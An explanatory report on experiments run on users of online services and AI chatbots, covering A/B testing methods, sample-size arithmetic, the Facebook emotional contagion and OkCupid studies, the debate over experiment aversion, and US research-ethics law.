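# Who may experiment on users with AI: platforms, outside researchers and third-party deployers

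## What is an experiment on users, and who runs one?

An experiment on users is a randomised comparison on a live online service. The experimenter randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of the service and measures how the two groups then differ, following the same logic as a randomised trial in medicine. Technology companies call this an A/B test. Social scientists who do it to answer a research question call it a field experiment, because it takes place in people's ordinary surroundings rather than in a laboratory.

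Large companies routinely experiment on their users. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020), an insider account, reports that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were running over 20,000 experiments a year, and that anyone who visited Bing, Google or LinkedIn was in tens of them at once. Companies now test AI chatbots in the same way. These tests may vary how a chatbot talks to people about their health or politics, so they bear directly on AI influence, meaning the effects of an AI system on what people believe, feel, decide or come to depend on.

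Companies mostly run such tests without asking each user. A university researcher who wants to do the same usually needs an ethics committee's approval first, and a business that has built its product on another company's AI model falls under different, looser rules. People outside rarely notice the difference, but they have argued about it publicly over cases like Facebook's 2012 experiment on emotion in the news feed and, later, a university team's AI persuasion experiment on Reddit.

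### How an A/B test works

Suppose a chatbot company wants to know whether a warmer tone makes people come back more often. It first has to split its users into two groups. Software combines each account number with a code for the experiment and feeds the result into a hash function, a calculation whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. Half the possible outputs assign the user to the old tone and half to the new one. According to *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments* (Li, Jamkhande and colleagues, 2022), the method must handle hundreds of thousands of requests a second, keep each experiment's split independent of all the others, and put people back in the same group whenever they return.

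The company then switches on the warmer tone for the treatment group and keeps the existing tone for the control group. The treatment group is usually a small share of users at first. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* gives 0.1% of people as the usual starting point for a new search feature. In the systems that Kohavi and colleagues describe, software recalculates the main results as often as every 15 minutes, shuts the experiment down if something has gone badly wrong, and otherwise extends it to more people.

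The three companies next choose the outcome that will decide the experiment. They compute over 1,000 metrics for each one, from clicks to revenue to crashes, so some will always appear to have improved. To guard against this, they agree beforehand to judge the result by one metric or a handful. Sessions per user is often included, on the theory that people who visit more often find the product useful.

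After a week or two, analysts compare the groups' averages and calculate how likely it is that chance alone produced a gap that large. They also check that users were assigned to the groups correctly. Kohavi and colleagues give the example of an intended even split that ended with 821,588 people in one group and 815,482 in the other. Chance would produce a split this uneven only about twice in a million tries, so something has gone wrong with the assignment, and the company throws the result away.

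Then somebody decides whether to release the change to everyone. Usually they shouldn't, because about two-thirds of the ideas these companies tested failed to improve the metric they were meant to improve, and in search the failure rate was 80–90%. This is the best argument for testing, since the people who proposed those ideas presumably expected them to work.

It also gives the choice of metric a lot of influence over the product. A former Meta data scientist told a jury in Oakland that the company had rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because of core metrics (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). One such decision may not matter much, but a company that ships whatever raises visits will, after thousands of tests, have a product that is very good at raising visits, regardless of its other effects on people.

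### Why randomisation shows causes

Suppose instead that the company had offered the warm tone as an optional setting, and found a month later that the people who chose it were lonelier than the rest. The warm tone might have made them lonelier, or lonely people might have been more likely to choose it. Analysts can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as age or past use, but not for unrecorded ones, such as a recent divorce.

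Random assignment removes this problem because a hash of an account number is unrelated to whether someone is getting divorced. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything, including whatever nobody thought to measure. The only possible explanations for a difference between them are then the change to the product and random noise, according to *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020). Companies can use statistics to estimate how much noise to expect, and can check the estimate by running an "A/A test", in which both groups get the identical product. At the usual 5% threshold, about one metric in twenty should still show a "significant" difference. If many more do, the system is producing too many false positives.

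### Why scale matters

The number of people an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. Researchers usually express this size as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary anyway). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offered a rule that is simple enough to memorise. For two equal groups,

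people needed per group ≈ 16/d²

The rule holds for 80% power at the 5% significance level. This means the study will detect a real effect of size d four times in five, and will wrongly report an effect about one time in twenty when there is none.

The 16 comes from the bell curve. With n people in each group, the gap between the two averages has a standard error, or typical chance error, of √(2/n) standard deviations. An observed gap counts as significant if it exceeds about two standard errors. For that to happen four times in five, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So the true gap, d, must be about 2.84 × √(2/n) standard deviations, and squaring gives n ≈ 16/d².

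| Effect size (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 400 |
| 0.1 | about 1,600 |
| 0.02 | about 40,000 |

The approximation is good. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives about 393 for d = 0.2 from the full formula. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting half the effect takes four times as many people, and detecting a tenth of it takes a hundred times as many.

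Even an effect as small as d = 0.02 can involve many people on a large platform. If people divide evenly on a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether they support some policy, that effect is a shift of one percentage point, or a million people out of 100 million users. A platform can easily detect an effect of that size. Kohavi and colleagues say that experiments at Bing, Google and LinkedIn commonly include over a million users, and by Lehr's rule a million people in two equal groups is enough to detect a d of about 0.006. A university study with 600 participants can't reliably detect a d much below 0.23.

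Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they find. If only a large gap can reach significance, the significant gaps that get published will include many lucky overestimates. Naqvi and colleagues therefore advise treating published effect sizes as upper bounds. The rule of 16 also assumes that each person is a separate observation. A school that assigns versions of a tutoring bot to whole classes of 20 needs almost twice as many pupils if classmates resemble each other even mildly (a correlation of 0.05 within classes).

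### Who runs experiments, and what they control

Three groups run these experiments. A platform is a company that runs a service with its own users, such as a social network or an AI chatbot. An outside researcher studies a service without working for the company behind it, usually from a university or nonprofit. A third-party deployer offers the public a product that uses another company's AI model, as a shop does with a support bot or a start-up does with a companion app.

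| | Platform | Outside researcher | Third-party deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Can change any part of it | Cannot change it, but can build a separate chatbot for a study | Writes the instructions and picks the model; the model's maker controls the rest |
| Assignment of users | Can randomise any of its users | Can randomise the people it recruits or reaches | Can randomise its own customers |
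| Logs | Holds all of them | Sees what participants or the company hand over | Holds those of its own product |
| Choice to publish | Its own | Usually its own, unless access comes with conditions | Its own |

Facebook researchers once ran an experiment that nobody outside the company could have run, whatever their budget. To study how news spreads, they randomly withheld some status updates from a pool of about 250 million users, as Puschmann and Bozdag recount in *All the world's a laboratory?*.

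The platform also decides whether to publish the result. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to see what happened when people stopped using Facebook and Instagram. According to internal documents, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) describes a court filing in which US school districts say the company called off further work and did not publish. Meta's spokesman said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Outsiders couldn't judge whether it was, because they learned of the study only through a lawsuit.

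Outside researchers who cannot alter ChatGPT can still randomise who uses it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this by assigning 625 users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Researchers can also experiment with a chatbot that they control. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) gave groups of participants different versions of a nutrition chatbot for seven weeks. Use fell over time in every group, and the only significant difference in engagement was that people with the full version used it on more days than people with the basic one. Researchers who run their own chatbot hold the logs and know exactly what varied, but they don't observe users of a popular service behaving as they normally would.

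Researchers who depend on a company's cooperation may not be free to publish either. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models may publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

Third-party deployers get less attention, though the tools they need are cheap and getting easier to use. Statsig sells A/B testing software to many companies. OpenAI announced that it was buying the firm in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), and Statsig had already played a central role in how OpenAI ships its own products. A plug-in now connects Statsig to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a product builder can change a live experiment by typing a request such as "Move this experiment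 to 50% rollout," one of OpenAI's examples.

Platform, outside researcher and third-party deployer are roles, and one organisation can play several. A university team that rents a commercial model and lets it post on a forum is an outside researcher in relation to the forum and a third-party deployer in relation to the model's maker. It can then be unclear which rules apply to the team.

### When the thing being tested talks back

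Companies test chatbots on users much as they test web pages. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tested the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta typically sent 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one for seven days, and measured success by engagement. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch raised engagement. The other barely changed how many people engaged and reduced how much they engaged by 2.9%.

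It is harder to define the treatment each person receives in such a test. When a company tests a blue button, everyone in the treatment group sees the same button, but when it tests a chatbot, no two people get the same treatment, because each person's messages shape the conversation. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical study of whether rude political conversation lowers people's trust in democracy. The study randomly assigns a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll to a chatbot instructed to be rude. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll opens with an insult and the exchange gets ruder. Both were assigned to the rude condition, but only the troll had a rude conversation, because of differences between the two people that existed before the study. Those differences may well affect their trust in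 democracy too.

Randomly assigning users to chatbots shows the average effect of being assigned to one chatbot instead of another. It does not, without further assumptions, show the effect of rudeness, flattery or empathy, because the amount of each was never random. This matters less to a company than to a scientist, because a company deciding which of two models to ship wants to know the effect of shipping one or the other, and its test measures that. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot changes minds has to do more, for instance randomise particular messages within the conversation, and doing that with a commercial chatbot requires control of the system.

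The system also changes over time. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that if a model is updated mid-study, researchers may compare two different systems while believing they have studied one. Meta released its eight versions over about nine months, roughly one every five weeks, so a seven-week study of those characters would probably have run into a new one. If both groups use the chatbot over the same period, researchers can still compare them after an update, but the result is an average over two systems, and the older one is no longer available to anyone who wants to repeat the study. A company can change a chatbot's instructions at any time and knows when it has done so, but outside researchers may not.

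### Experiments, data and tests without users

People often use "research on AI platforms" to cover three activities that raise quite different problems.

Experimenting on users means changing what they receive in order to see what happens to them. Informed consent is the main concern because the study itself might harm them.

Obtaining data about users changes nothing for them, so the main worry is privacy. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations which found that 28.8% of use was for practical guidance, while only 1.9% of messages dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Records like these show what people do with a chatbot, but on their own they cannot easily show what the chatbot does to people, for the same reason as with the optional warm tone. However, an outsider who obtained the logs of a platform's A/B test, including the group assignments,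 could draw causal conclusions without having experimented on anyone.

Testing the system involves no users. According to a WIRED investigation covered in *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026), hundreds of contractors on a Meta project posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex. No real teenager took part, so the likely obstacle to such work is the rival company's terms of service rather than research ethics. Much of the testing inside companies also involves no users. In 2023 Google ran 719,326 quality tests that relied on outside raters, compared with 16,871 experiments on live search traffic.

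A test of this sort shows what a chatbot will say to a teenager in distress, but not what happens to the teenager afterwards. Some researchers hope to narrow that gap with simulated people. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model takes on a user's characteristics and supplies the response that the user would have given. But the framework also includes responses from a sample of real people alongside the simulated ones, so somebody still has to run the experiment on humans first.

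## What did the Facebook emotional contagion study do, and why was it disputed?

In June 2014 Facebook and two academics published the results of an experiment in which the company had spent a week making some users' news feeds gloomier and others' more cheerful, without telling them. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, wrote the paper with Jeffrey Hancock, a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory, who had been Hancock's graduate student during the experiment. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, concluded that emotions spread online even between people who do not interact directly. Most of the argument that followed was about consent and ethical review, because nobody had asked the 689,003 people in the study for their consent and no ethics committee had approved it.

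### What Facebook changed and measured

Facebook's News Feed has always shown users only some of their friends' posts, because there are too many to read. From 11 to 18 January 2012, the company changed which posts it left out for a random group of people who used the site in English. Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. Facebook withheld positive posts in one experiment and negative posts in a parallel one.

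Each emotional post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of a user's feed, depending on the user's ID number. The chance applied separately each time the user loaded the feed, so a post missing in the morning might appear in the evening. Friends' own pages still showed all their posts, and private messages were unaffected.

Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random as the experimental group's. The experiments needed separate controls because about 47% of posts contained a positive word but only 22% contained a negative one. Withholding positive posts therefore removed about twice as many posts from a feed, and seeing fewer posts might itself change how people write.

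The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in users' own status updates that week. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something, and together they wrote over 122 million words.

| Posts withheld | Positive words, as a share of all words users wrote | Negative words, as a share of all words users wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | down 0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | up 0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
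| Negative | up 0.06 points (d = 0.008) | down 0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

These effects are very small. A fall of 0.1 percentage points is one fewer positive word in every thousand. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, and at that rate would write one fewer positive word about every five weeks.

The reported d of 0.001 probably has a misplaced decimal point. With two equal groups, d is roughly twice the t statistic divided by the square root of the total number of people. The paper reports a t of 2.71 for that comparison, which included about 310,000 people, so d should be about 0.01. The same formula reproduces the paper's other three d values. By Lehr's rule, a study would need 16 million people per group to detect a d of 0.001 reliably.

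Kramer and colleagues argued that even an effect size of 0.001 matters at Facebook's scale, since in early 2013 it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. They also thought the direction of the effects mattered, because some theorists had suggested that reading about friends' happiness makes people miserable by comparison, and the experiment suggested the opposite.

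The biggest change was in how much people wrote. Users wrote 3.3% fewer words when Facebook withheld positive posts, and 0.3% fewer when it withheld negative ones. A product team would want this kind of result, and the paper describes the experiment as one of Facebook's regular tests of the feed, meant to find out whether emotional posts are more engaging.

### What word counts can show about mood

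Kramer and colleagues inferred people's feelings from word counts. They defended this by noting that scores from the word-counting software they used correlate with self-reported well-being and physiological measures. This gives the method some support, but it doesn't show that a change of one word in a thousand reflects a change in mood.

Some errors of a simple word count, such as scoring "I'm not happy" as positive, occur in both the treatment and control groups, so they mostly blur a real effect and are unlikely to create a false one. A harder problem is that people adjust what they write to suit their audience. Someone whose feed is full of bad news may leave out a promotion to be tactful, while feeling as cheerful as before.

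The researchers considered whether users were merely copying their friends' words. They thought copying couldn't be the whole explanation, because people who saw fewer negative posts also wrote more positive words. But removing negative posts from a feed leaves a larger share of positive ones to copy. The experiment shows fairly convincingly that the feed changed what people wrote, though it is much less clear whether it changed how they felt.

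The study also couldn't show whether it harmed anyone. About 620,000 of the 689,003 people posted during the week, and anyone who felt too low to post contributed no words to count. An average effect of d = 0.02 could mean that everyone shifted slightly, or that nearly everyone was unaffected and a few people felt much worse. The paper lists viewing Facebook in English as the condition for inclusion and mentions no screening for age or depression.

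Researchers could also study emotional contagion without altering anyone's feed. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (2014), Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, including Kramer, used the weather. Rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts, and also of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. The team still needed data on millions of Facebook users. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (2015), Ferrara and Yang cited the ethical problems of manipulating content and instead observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week. They used a statistical model to discount some other reasons why people's posts might resemble what they had just read. Observing users this way is less intrusive than altering their feeds but also less conclusive, because friends often have the same things to be happy or sad about.

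### How the study avoided ethics review

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve a university's research on people. Cornell's IRB considered the Facebook project and decided that it did not need the board's approval. The researchers told their journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), that Facebook had conducted the experiment "for internal purposes", so the project fell outside Cornell's programme for protecting research participants. Cornell later confirmed this.

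The reasoning depends on dividing the project in two. Facebook ran the experiment and was not bound by the Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human subjects. The academics then only analysed existing data, which changed nothing for users. Cornell said its researchers had taken part only in initial discussions, the analysis and the writing.

The paper's credits, however, list all three authors as having designed the research, and Kramer alone as having performed it and analysed the data. Such credits are brief and sometimes overstate a person's role, so they don't prove much. But if these are accurate, the academics helped decide what would happen to users, which is the part of a study that an ethics committee most needs to see.

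The researchers also said that users had consented. Everyone who opens a Facebook account accepts its Data Use Policy, which the paper describes as "constituting informed consent for this research". Just before this claim, the paper explains that software did all the word counting, so no researcher read anyone's posts. Automated counting is a good answer to concerns about privacy, but the main complaint was that Facebook had changed what people saw. Informed consent requires that people know what a study involves and can refuse to take part, but Facebook's users had not heard of the study and so had no chance to refuse.

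In July 2014 PNAS attached a formal warning to the paper. Verma, the editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that obtaining consent and letting people opt out are best practice in most instances under the Common Rule, which PNAS policy requires authors to follow. As a private company, however, Facebook did not have to follow the rule when it collected the data, and the rule did not stop the academics from using them. Verma stood by the decision to publish but expressed concern that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with those principles. The journal did not retract the paper. It also published a correction stating that Guillory had been at Cornell at the time.

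According to the editor, everyone had followed the rules that applied to them, but no ethics committee had reviewed the experiment on 689,003 people.

### OkCupid's false match scores

That same month, Christian Rudder, co-founder of the dating site OkCupid, published a blog post about the company's own experiments, apparently to join the argument. Rudder (2014) wrote in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time.

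The test that drew most criticism concerned OkCupid's match percentage, a score calculated from users' answers to personality questions. High scores predicted longer conversations and more exchanges of contact details. But people could see the scores, so perhaps couples got on because OkCupid had told them they would. To separate the two explanations, the company told some pairs with a true score of 30% that they were a 90% match. According to Quartz's *OkCupid experimented on users and proved everyone just looks at the pictures*, these people became more likely to reply to each other and to keep talking for at least four messages. OkCupid also told some good matches that their score was 30%, and The Register (2014) reported that they were less likely to have a conversation.

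The design is neat, but there may be no honest way to run it, because it tests how a false match score affects users. It also went further than Facebook's experiment. Facebook withheld true posts from a feed that was already selective, while OkCupid gave users false information about what they had come to the site for. Fortune's *OkCupid we experiment on users too* (2014) said the company had in effect lied to them.

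OkCupid did tell people afterwards, which researchers call debriefing. In the interview *It's Not OK Cupid*, Zwillich and Rudder discussed the complaint that a false low score might have led a user to pass over a good partner. Rudder answered that the company had notified every user who sent a message under a test percentage. On that description, OkCupid would not have notified the people the complaint was about, who saw a false 30%, lost interest and never wrote.

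### Grimmelmann and "IRB laundering"

James Grimmelmann, a law professor, became the most persistent critic of Facebook and OkCupid. In *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015), he argued that the companies' studies of their users were social psychology experiments, and that academics running similar ones at a university would typically need participants' informed consent and approval from an institutional review board (IRB). Facebook, OkCupid and the academics who worked with Facebook had obtained neither informed consent nor IRB approval.

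He thought the most urgent problem was what he called IRB laundering, in which a regulated institution avoids review and consent by handing enough of the work to an unregulated one. A professor could help plan an experiment, let a company carry it out, receive the data and then tell the university that the data already existed, so the university would see only the harmless part of the project. If this is allowed, any academic with a friend at a technology company can skip ethics review, and those who submit to it put themselves at a disadvantage for nothing.

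"Laundering" implies intent, and there is little evidence of that. Facebook tests its feed continually and might well have run this experiment without Cornell. But the argument doesn't depend on intent, because the gap exists whether or not these researchers meant to use it, and someone else could use it deliberately.

Grimmelmann also tried to get the law enforced. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* quotes his account of writing to the Federal Trade Commission, the federal research ethics office, both companies and the attorney general of Maryland, whose state law he believed covered the companies. In one letter he complained that Facebook's user agreement had not warned people that they were signing up to be test subjects. Techdirt disputed his reading of the law.

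Oddly, Facebook got into trouble because it published the study. Grimmelmann's explanation, excerpted in The Laboratorium's *Do You Consent?* (2015), is that company data scientists who publish in peer-reviewed journals are acting like academics, while their employer has quite different values. That seems to explain why people were angry, but it is less comforting as a guide to policy, since a company can avoid this kind of criticism by not publishing its results.

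### Meyer and the "A/B illusion"

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, thought the critics were mistaken about experiments in general. She had already written a brief, mostly favourable defence of the Facebook study in *Nature* with five other ethicists, and another 28 had signed it. She then set out a broader argument in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*.

Companies, hospitals and governments constantly change what they do without asking their customers. New drugs need evidence first, but most changes don't. Suppose a company could give everyone version A or everyone version B without complaint, and doesn't know which is better. If it gives each version to half of its users, each person receives something the company could have imposed anyway, and has no less say than before. The only difference is that someone learns which version works better. Meyer used the term "A/B illusion" for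 cases where people find the test more suspicious than an untested launch. In an op-ed whose opening the Petrie-Flom Center (2015) reproduces, she and a co-author applied the idea to Facebook and OkCupid and called the public outrage misguided.

Her best example is the education company Pearson, which added encouraging messages to its software in some schools but not others. The press criticised the experiment, though nobody seems to have objected to the earlier software, which had no encouraging messages for anyone. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so if Pearson had trusted its instincts instead of running the test, it might have given everyone the worse version.

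The argument requires that neither version be objectionable in itself and that neither be known to be worse. Facebook has a decent case that it met the second condition, because researchers disagreed in 2012 about whether friends' good news cheers people up or depresses them. Whether it met the first is more doubtful, because users would surely have complained if Facebook had announced that it would hide up to 90% of friends' happy posts from everybody. OkCupid fails the first condition outright, because no dating site could expect its users to accept a policy of telling all of them that bad matches were good ones.

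Secrecy also matters. When a company changes a product for everyone, users can compare their experiences, journalists can write about the change and people can leave. A hidden change to a random set of accounts is much harder to notice. This objection applies only to randomising without telling anyone.

### Do people really object to experiments?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested whether people suffer from the A/B illusion in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. They asked 5,873 people across 16 studies to judge imaginary decisions. In the first study, a hospital director wanted to reduce deadly infections. Some participants read that he had safety precautions printed on all doctors' badges, some that he put them on posters in every room, and some that he randomly assigned patients to one or the other. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate)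 to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

The researchers found the same pattern, usually weaker, in stories about genetic testing, self-driving cars and pensions, but not in one about basic income. Healthcare professionals reacted much as the public did. In the four studies where the researchers coded people's reasons, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% made that complaint about a policy applied to everyone, although nobody had asked the people affected by it either.

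Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, objected to the statistics. Each participant had rated only one option, which can make people appear to dislike experiments when nobody does. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, then 60% will object to being given a dairy or peanut dessert at random, even though none of them dislikes randomness. The fair comparison is between the experiment and the option each person likes least. When Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this for seven of the nine scenarios, the experiment scored 3.48 and the least-liked option 3.44, so the aversion disappeared.

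They thought the other two scenarios, both medical, had a different flaw. A director who puts up posters seems to be doing what he can, but one who tests posters against badges evidently knows two ways to save lives and gives each patient only one. They also pointed out that Facebook and OkCupid had tested policies that were objectionable in themselves.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered the statistical point by having the same people rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, the 1,955 participants still rated the experiment below their least favourite policy on average. About 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, a clear case of Meyer's illusion. But opinion was split, with participants ranking the experiment worst 44% of the time and best 37% of the time.

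In *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, Mažar (2023) and two colleagues challenged the finding again, reporting seven replications with 5,200 participants. One copied an original study exactly, and the other six varied the wording, the recruitment platform and the country. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, only the exact copy reproduced the aversion. Even telling the story in the past tense instead of the present might change people's reactions.

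Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that a successful exact replication supports the finding, and that the other six studies had changed several things at once, so nobody could tell which change had made the difference. Participants had to judge several hospitals on six questions each and may have stopped paying attention. Some of the six measures did show aversion. Bas and colleagues are right that these null results explain little, but Meyer claimed that the illusion is common, and a common illusion should still appear after some rewording.

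People's stated views on experiments may also differ from the choices they make. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about a programme that helps poor households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% said an experiment was the most morally appropriate way to run it. When a separate group made the choice for 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of a small sample of policymakers and practitioners. But these people were deciding for others and could earn money by predicting the results, so their choices don't show whether Facebook's users would have been willing to be experimented on themselves.

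Some people do object to an experiment while accepting both of the things it compares, but how many depends heavily on the situation and the wording. That supports Meyer's general point more than it supports Facebook or OkCupid, because hardly anyone in these studies was judging a lie or a secret test of their own emotions. Someone who notices the inconsistency can resolve it by accepting more experiments or by demanding more say over untested changes. Meyer and colleagues allow that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy.

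### What Facebook changed afterwards

Facebook responded by setting up an internal review process. In October 2014 its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced training for new engineers and written guidelines for research. Studies of particular groups of people or of deeply personal matters such as emotions, and collaborations with academics, would get closer review before they began. A panel of senior researchers and staff from the engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams would do the reviews. Two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, published an account of the process in a law journal in 2016.

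Under these rules, someone would probably have questioned the contagion study before it ran. But the reviewers worked for Facebook, whereas a university IRB must include at least one member from outside the institution. Schroepfer also did not promise to ask users for consent.

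## What rules bind a company that experiments on its own users?

Facebook could design its own review process in 2014 because no law clearly required it to have one. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law specifically about A/B tests. A company that wants to try a warmer chatbot on half its users has to check several laws on other subjects, such as government-funded science, dishonest business practices and personal data. Some of these apply to the test, but they rarely require the company to ask users first or tell them afterwards.

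### The Common Rule and product tests

The Common Rule applies only to research involving human subjects. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", which can include testing and evaluation. A human subject is a living person whom the investigator studies through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. Intervention includes manipulating someone's environment for research purposes, which seems to describe hiding posts in a news feed or making a chatbot friendlier.

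However, the rule applies only to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. Universities are covered because they sign an agreement with the government when they take federal research money. A company that pays for its own product tests has signed no such agreement. It would be covered if it took a federal grant to study its users, but only for that study. The Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for research on drugs and medical devices, whoever funds it, as Meyer (2018) explains in *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers*. If a therapy chatbot counted as a medical device, its maker might well need an ethics committee's approval to test it on patients.

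Many product tests would not count as research even if they were federally funded. Guidance from HHS, the US health department, distinguishes research from quality improvement, which means checking whether your own service works and making it better. HHS doesn't consider it research when a group of hospitals adopts a procedure known to reduce prescription errors, then checks its records to see whether errors fell. A hospital that tries an untested treatment partly to establish scientific evidence of how well it works may be doing research. The guidance is non-binding and concerns healthcare, but the same definition of research would apply to a technology company.

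The difference therefore lies in the purpose, and a company usually has more than one. Meyer points out that Facebook learned something from the emotional contagion study about the bad effects of its own feed, which is a classic aim of quality improvement, but the study also contributed to social psychology. She thinks the way the paper discussed the wider literature suggests a research purpose. But if Facebook had written up the same results differently, or not at all, the experiment could easily have passed as pure quality improvement. Meyer believes this is true of virtually all company research. If so, extending the Common Rule to companies would mostly lead them to describe their experiments differently and publish less.

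That is a good argument against extending this rule, but it also shows that the rule has little to do with risk. Quality improvement doesn't have to benefit the customer. Meyer describes a test by Gary Loveman, an executive at the casino company Caesars, who put two sets of otherwise identical slot machines on a casino floor. One set kept 5% of the money players put in and the other kept 7%. Loveman had calculated that a player would need about forty hours at a machine to be confident of the difference. Players used both sets equally and lost more money on the second, so Caesars moved all its machines to 7%. The Common Rule did not apply to this experiment, because Caesars only wanted to learn about its own slot machines.

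President Clinton and a federal advisory committee were among those who had called for the Common Rule to cover private research. According to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014), the prevailing view was that this would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, given that most of the studies in question were low-risk and more like surveys than clinical trials.

### Maryland's House Bill 917

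Maryland had already removed the funding condition. House Bill 917, which took effect in October 2002, requires anyone who conducts research on a human subject to follow the federal regulations, regardless of who pays for it. The Maryland Attorney General (2002) told the governor that the bill filled a gap that a national bioethics commission had identified the year before. Counsel Stack's *Maryland Statutes § 13-2002* shows that the provision was still in the state code in 2026.

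In September 2014 Grimmelmann and his colleague Leslie Meltzer Henry sent the state's attorney general, Douglas Gansler, a letter accusing Facebook and OkCupid of breaking this law. MediaPost reported that they wanted a court order stopping both companies from experimenting on users without informed consent. The law also entitles anyone to see the minutes of an institutional review board, and Grimmelmann had asked both companies for theirs. Facebook refused and OkCupid didn't reply, which he took as an admission that neither had a board.

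In CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*, Facebook's spokesman replied that neither the Common Rule nor Maryland law applied to research conducted "under these circumstances", but didn't say which circumstances he meant. One of Facebook's lawyers had also repeatedly used the word "research" in a letter to Grimmelmann, who treated this as a concession.

Maryland's law probably didn't constrain Facebook much. It uses the federal definition of research, according to FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2001*, so whether it applied also depends on the meaning of "generalizable knowledge". Techdirt argued that Facebook ran the experiment to improve Facebook and only later shared some results. It also argued that, under Grimmelmann's reading, a website would need an ethics board to test two headlines, as would a company asking people whether they prefer Coke or Pepsi.

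Some of this criticism is unfair to Grimmelmann. The federal rule specifically exempts taste tests, and the attorney general's 2002 letter confirmed that Maryland researchers keep the federal exemptions. Techdirt also seems to treat generalizable knowledge as knowledge meant for the public, but HHS says a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish it. Grimmelmann has a decent case against the contagion study, which examined how emotions spread between people and drew conclusions about human beings in general. He would have a much weaker case against a test of which headline gets more clicks on a particular site. A chatbot test could fall on either side, because the same test could show whether a warm version brings people back to the app, which is a question about a product, and whether warmth makes lonely people dependent, which is a question about people.

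The Maryland Attorney General describes the law as covering research conducted in Maryland. Facebook is based in California and OkCupid was based in New York, so a court would have had to decide whether a company in another state conducts research in Maryland when it changes what users there see.

No court seems to have decided any of this. Gansler said his office would review the complaint and wanted to meet the companies, but he also said they had already stopped. That mattered because the law lets the attorney general go to court "to prevent" unlawful research, which is of little use against an experiment that ended in 2012. The state also can't sue once a federal agency has determined that an investigation isn't warranted, according to the 2005 text in Justia's *Maryland Health*. The review appears to have had no public result, and Gansler left office in January 2015.

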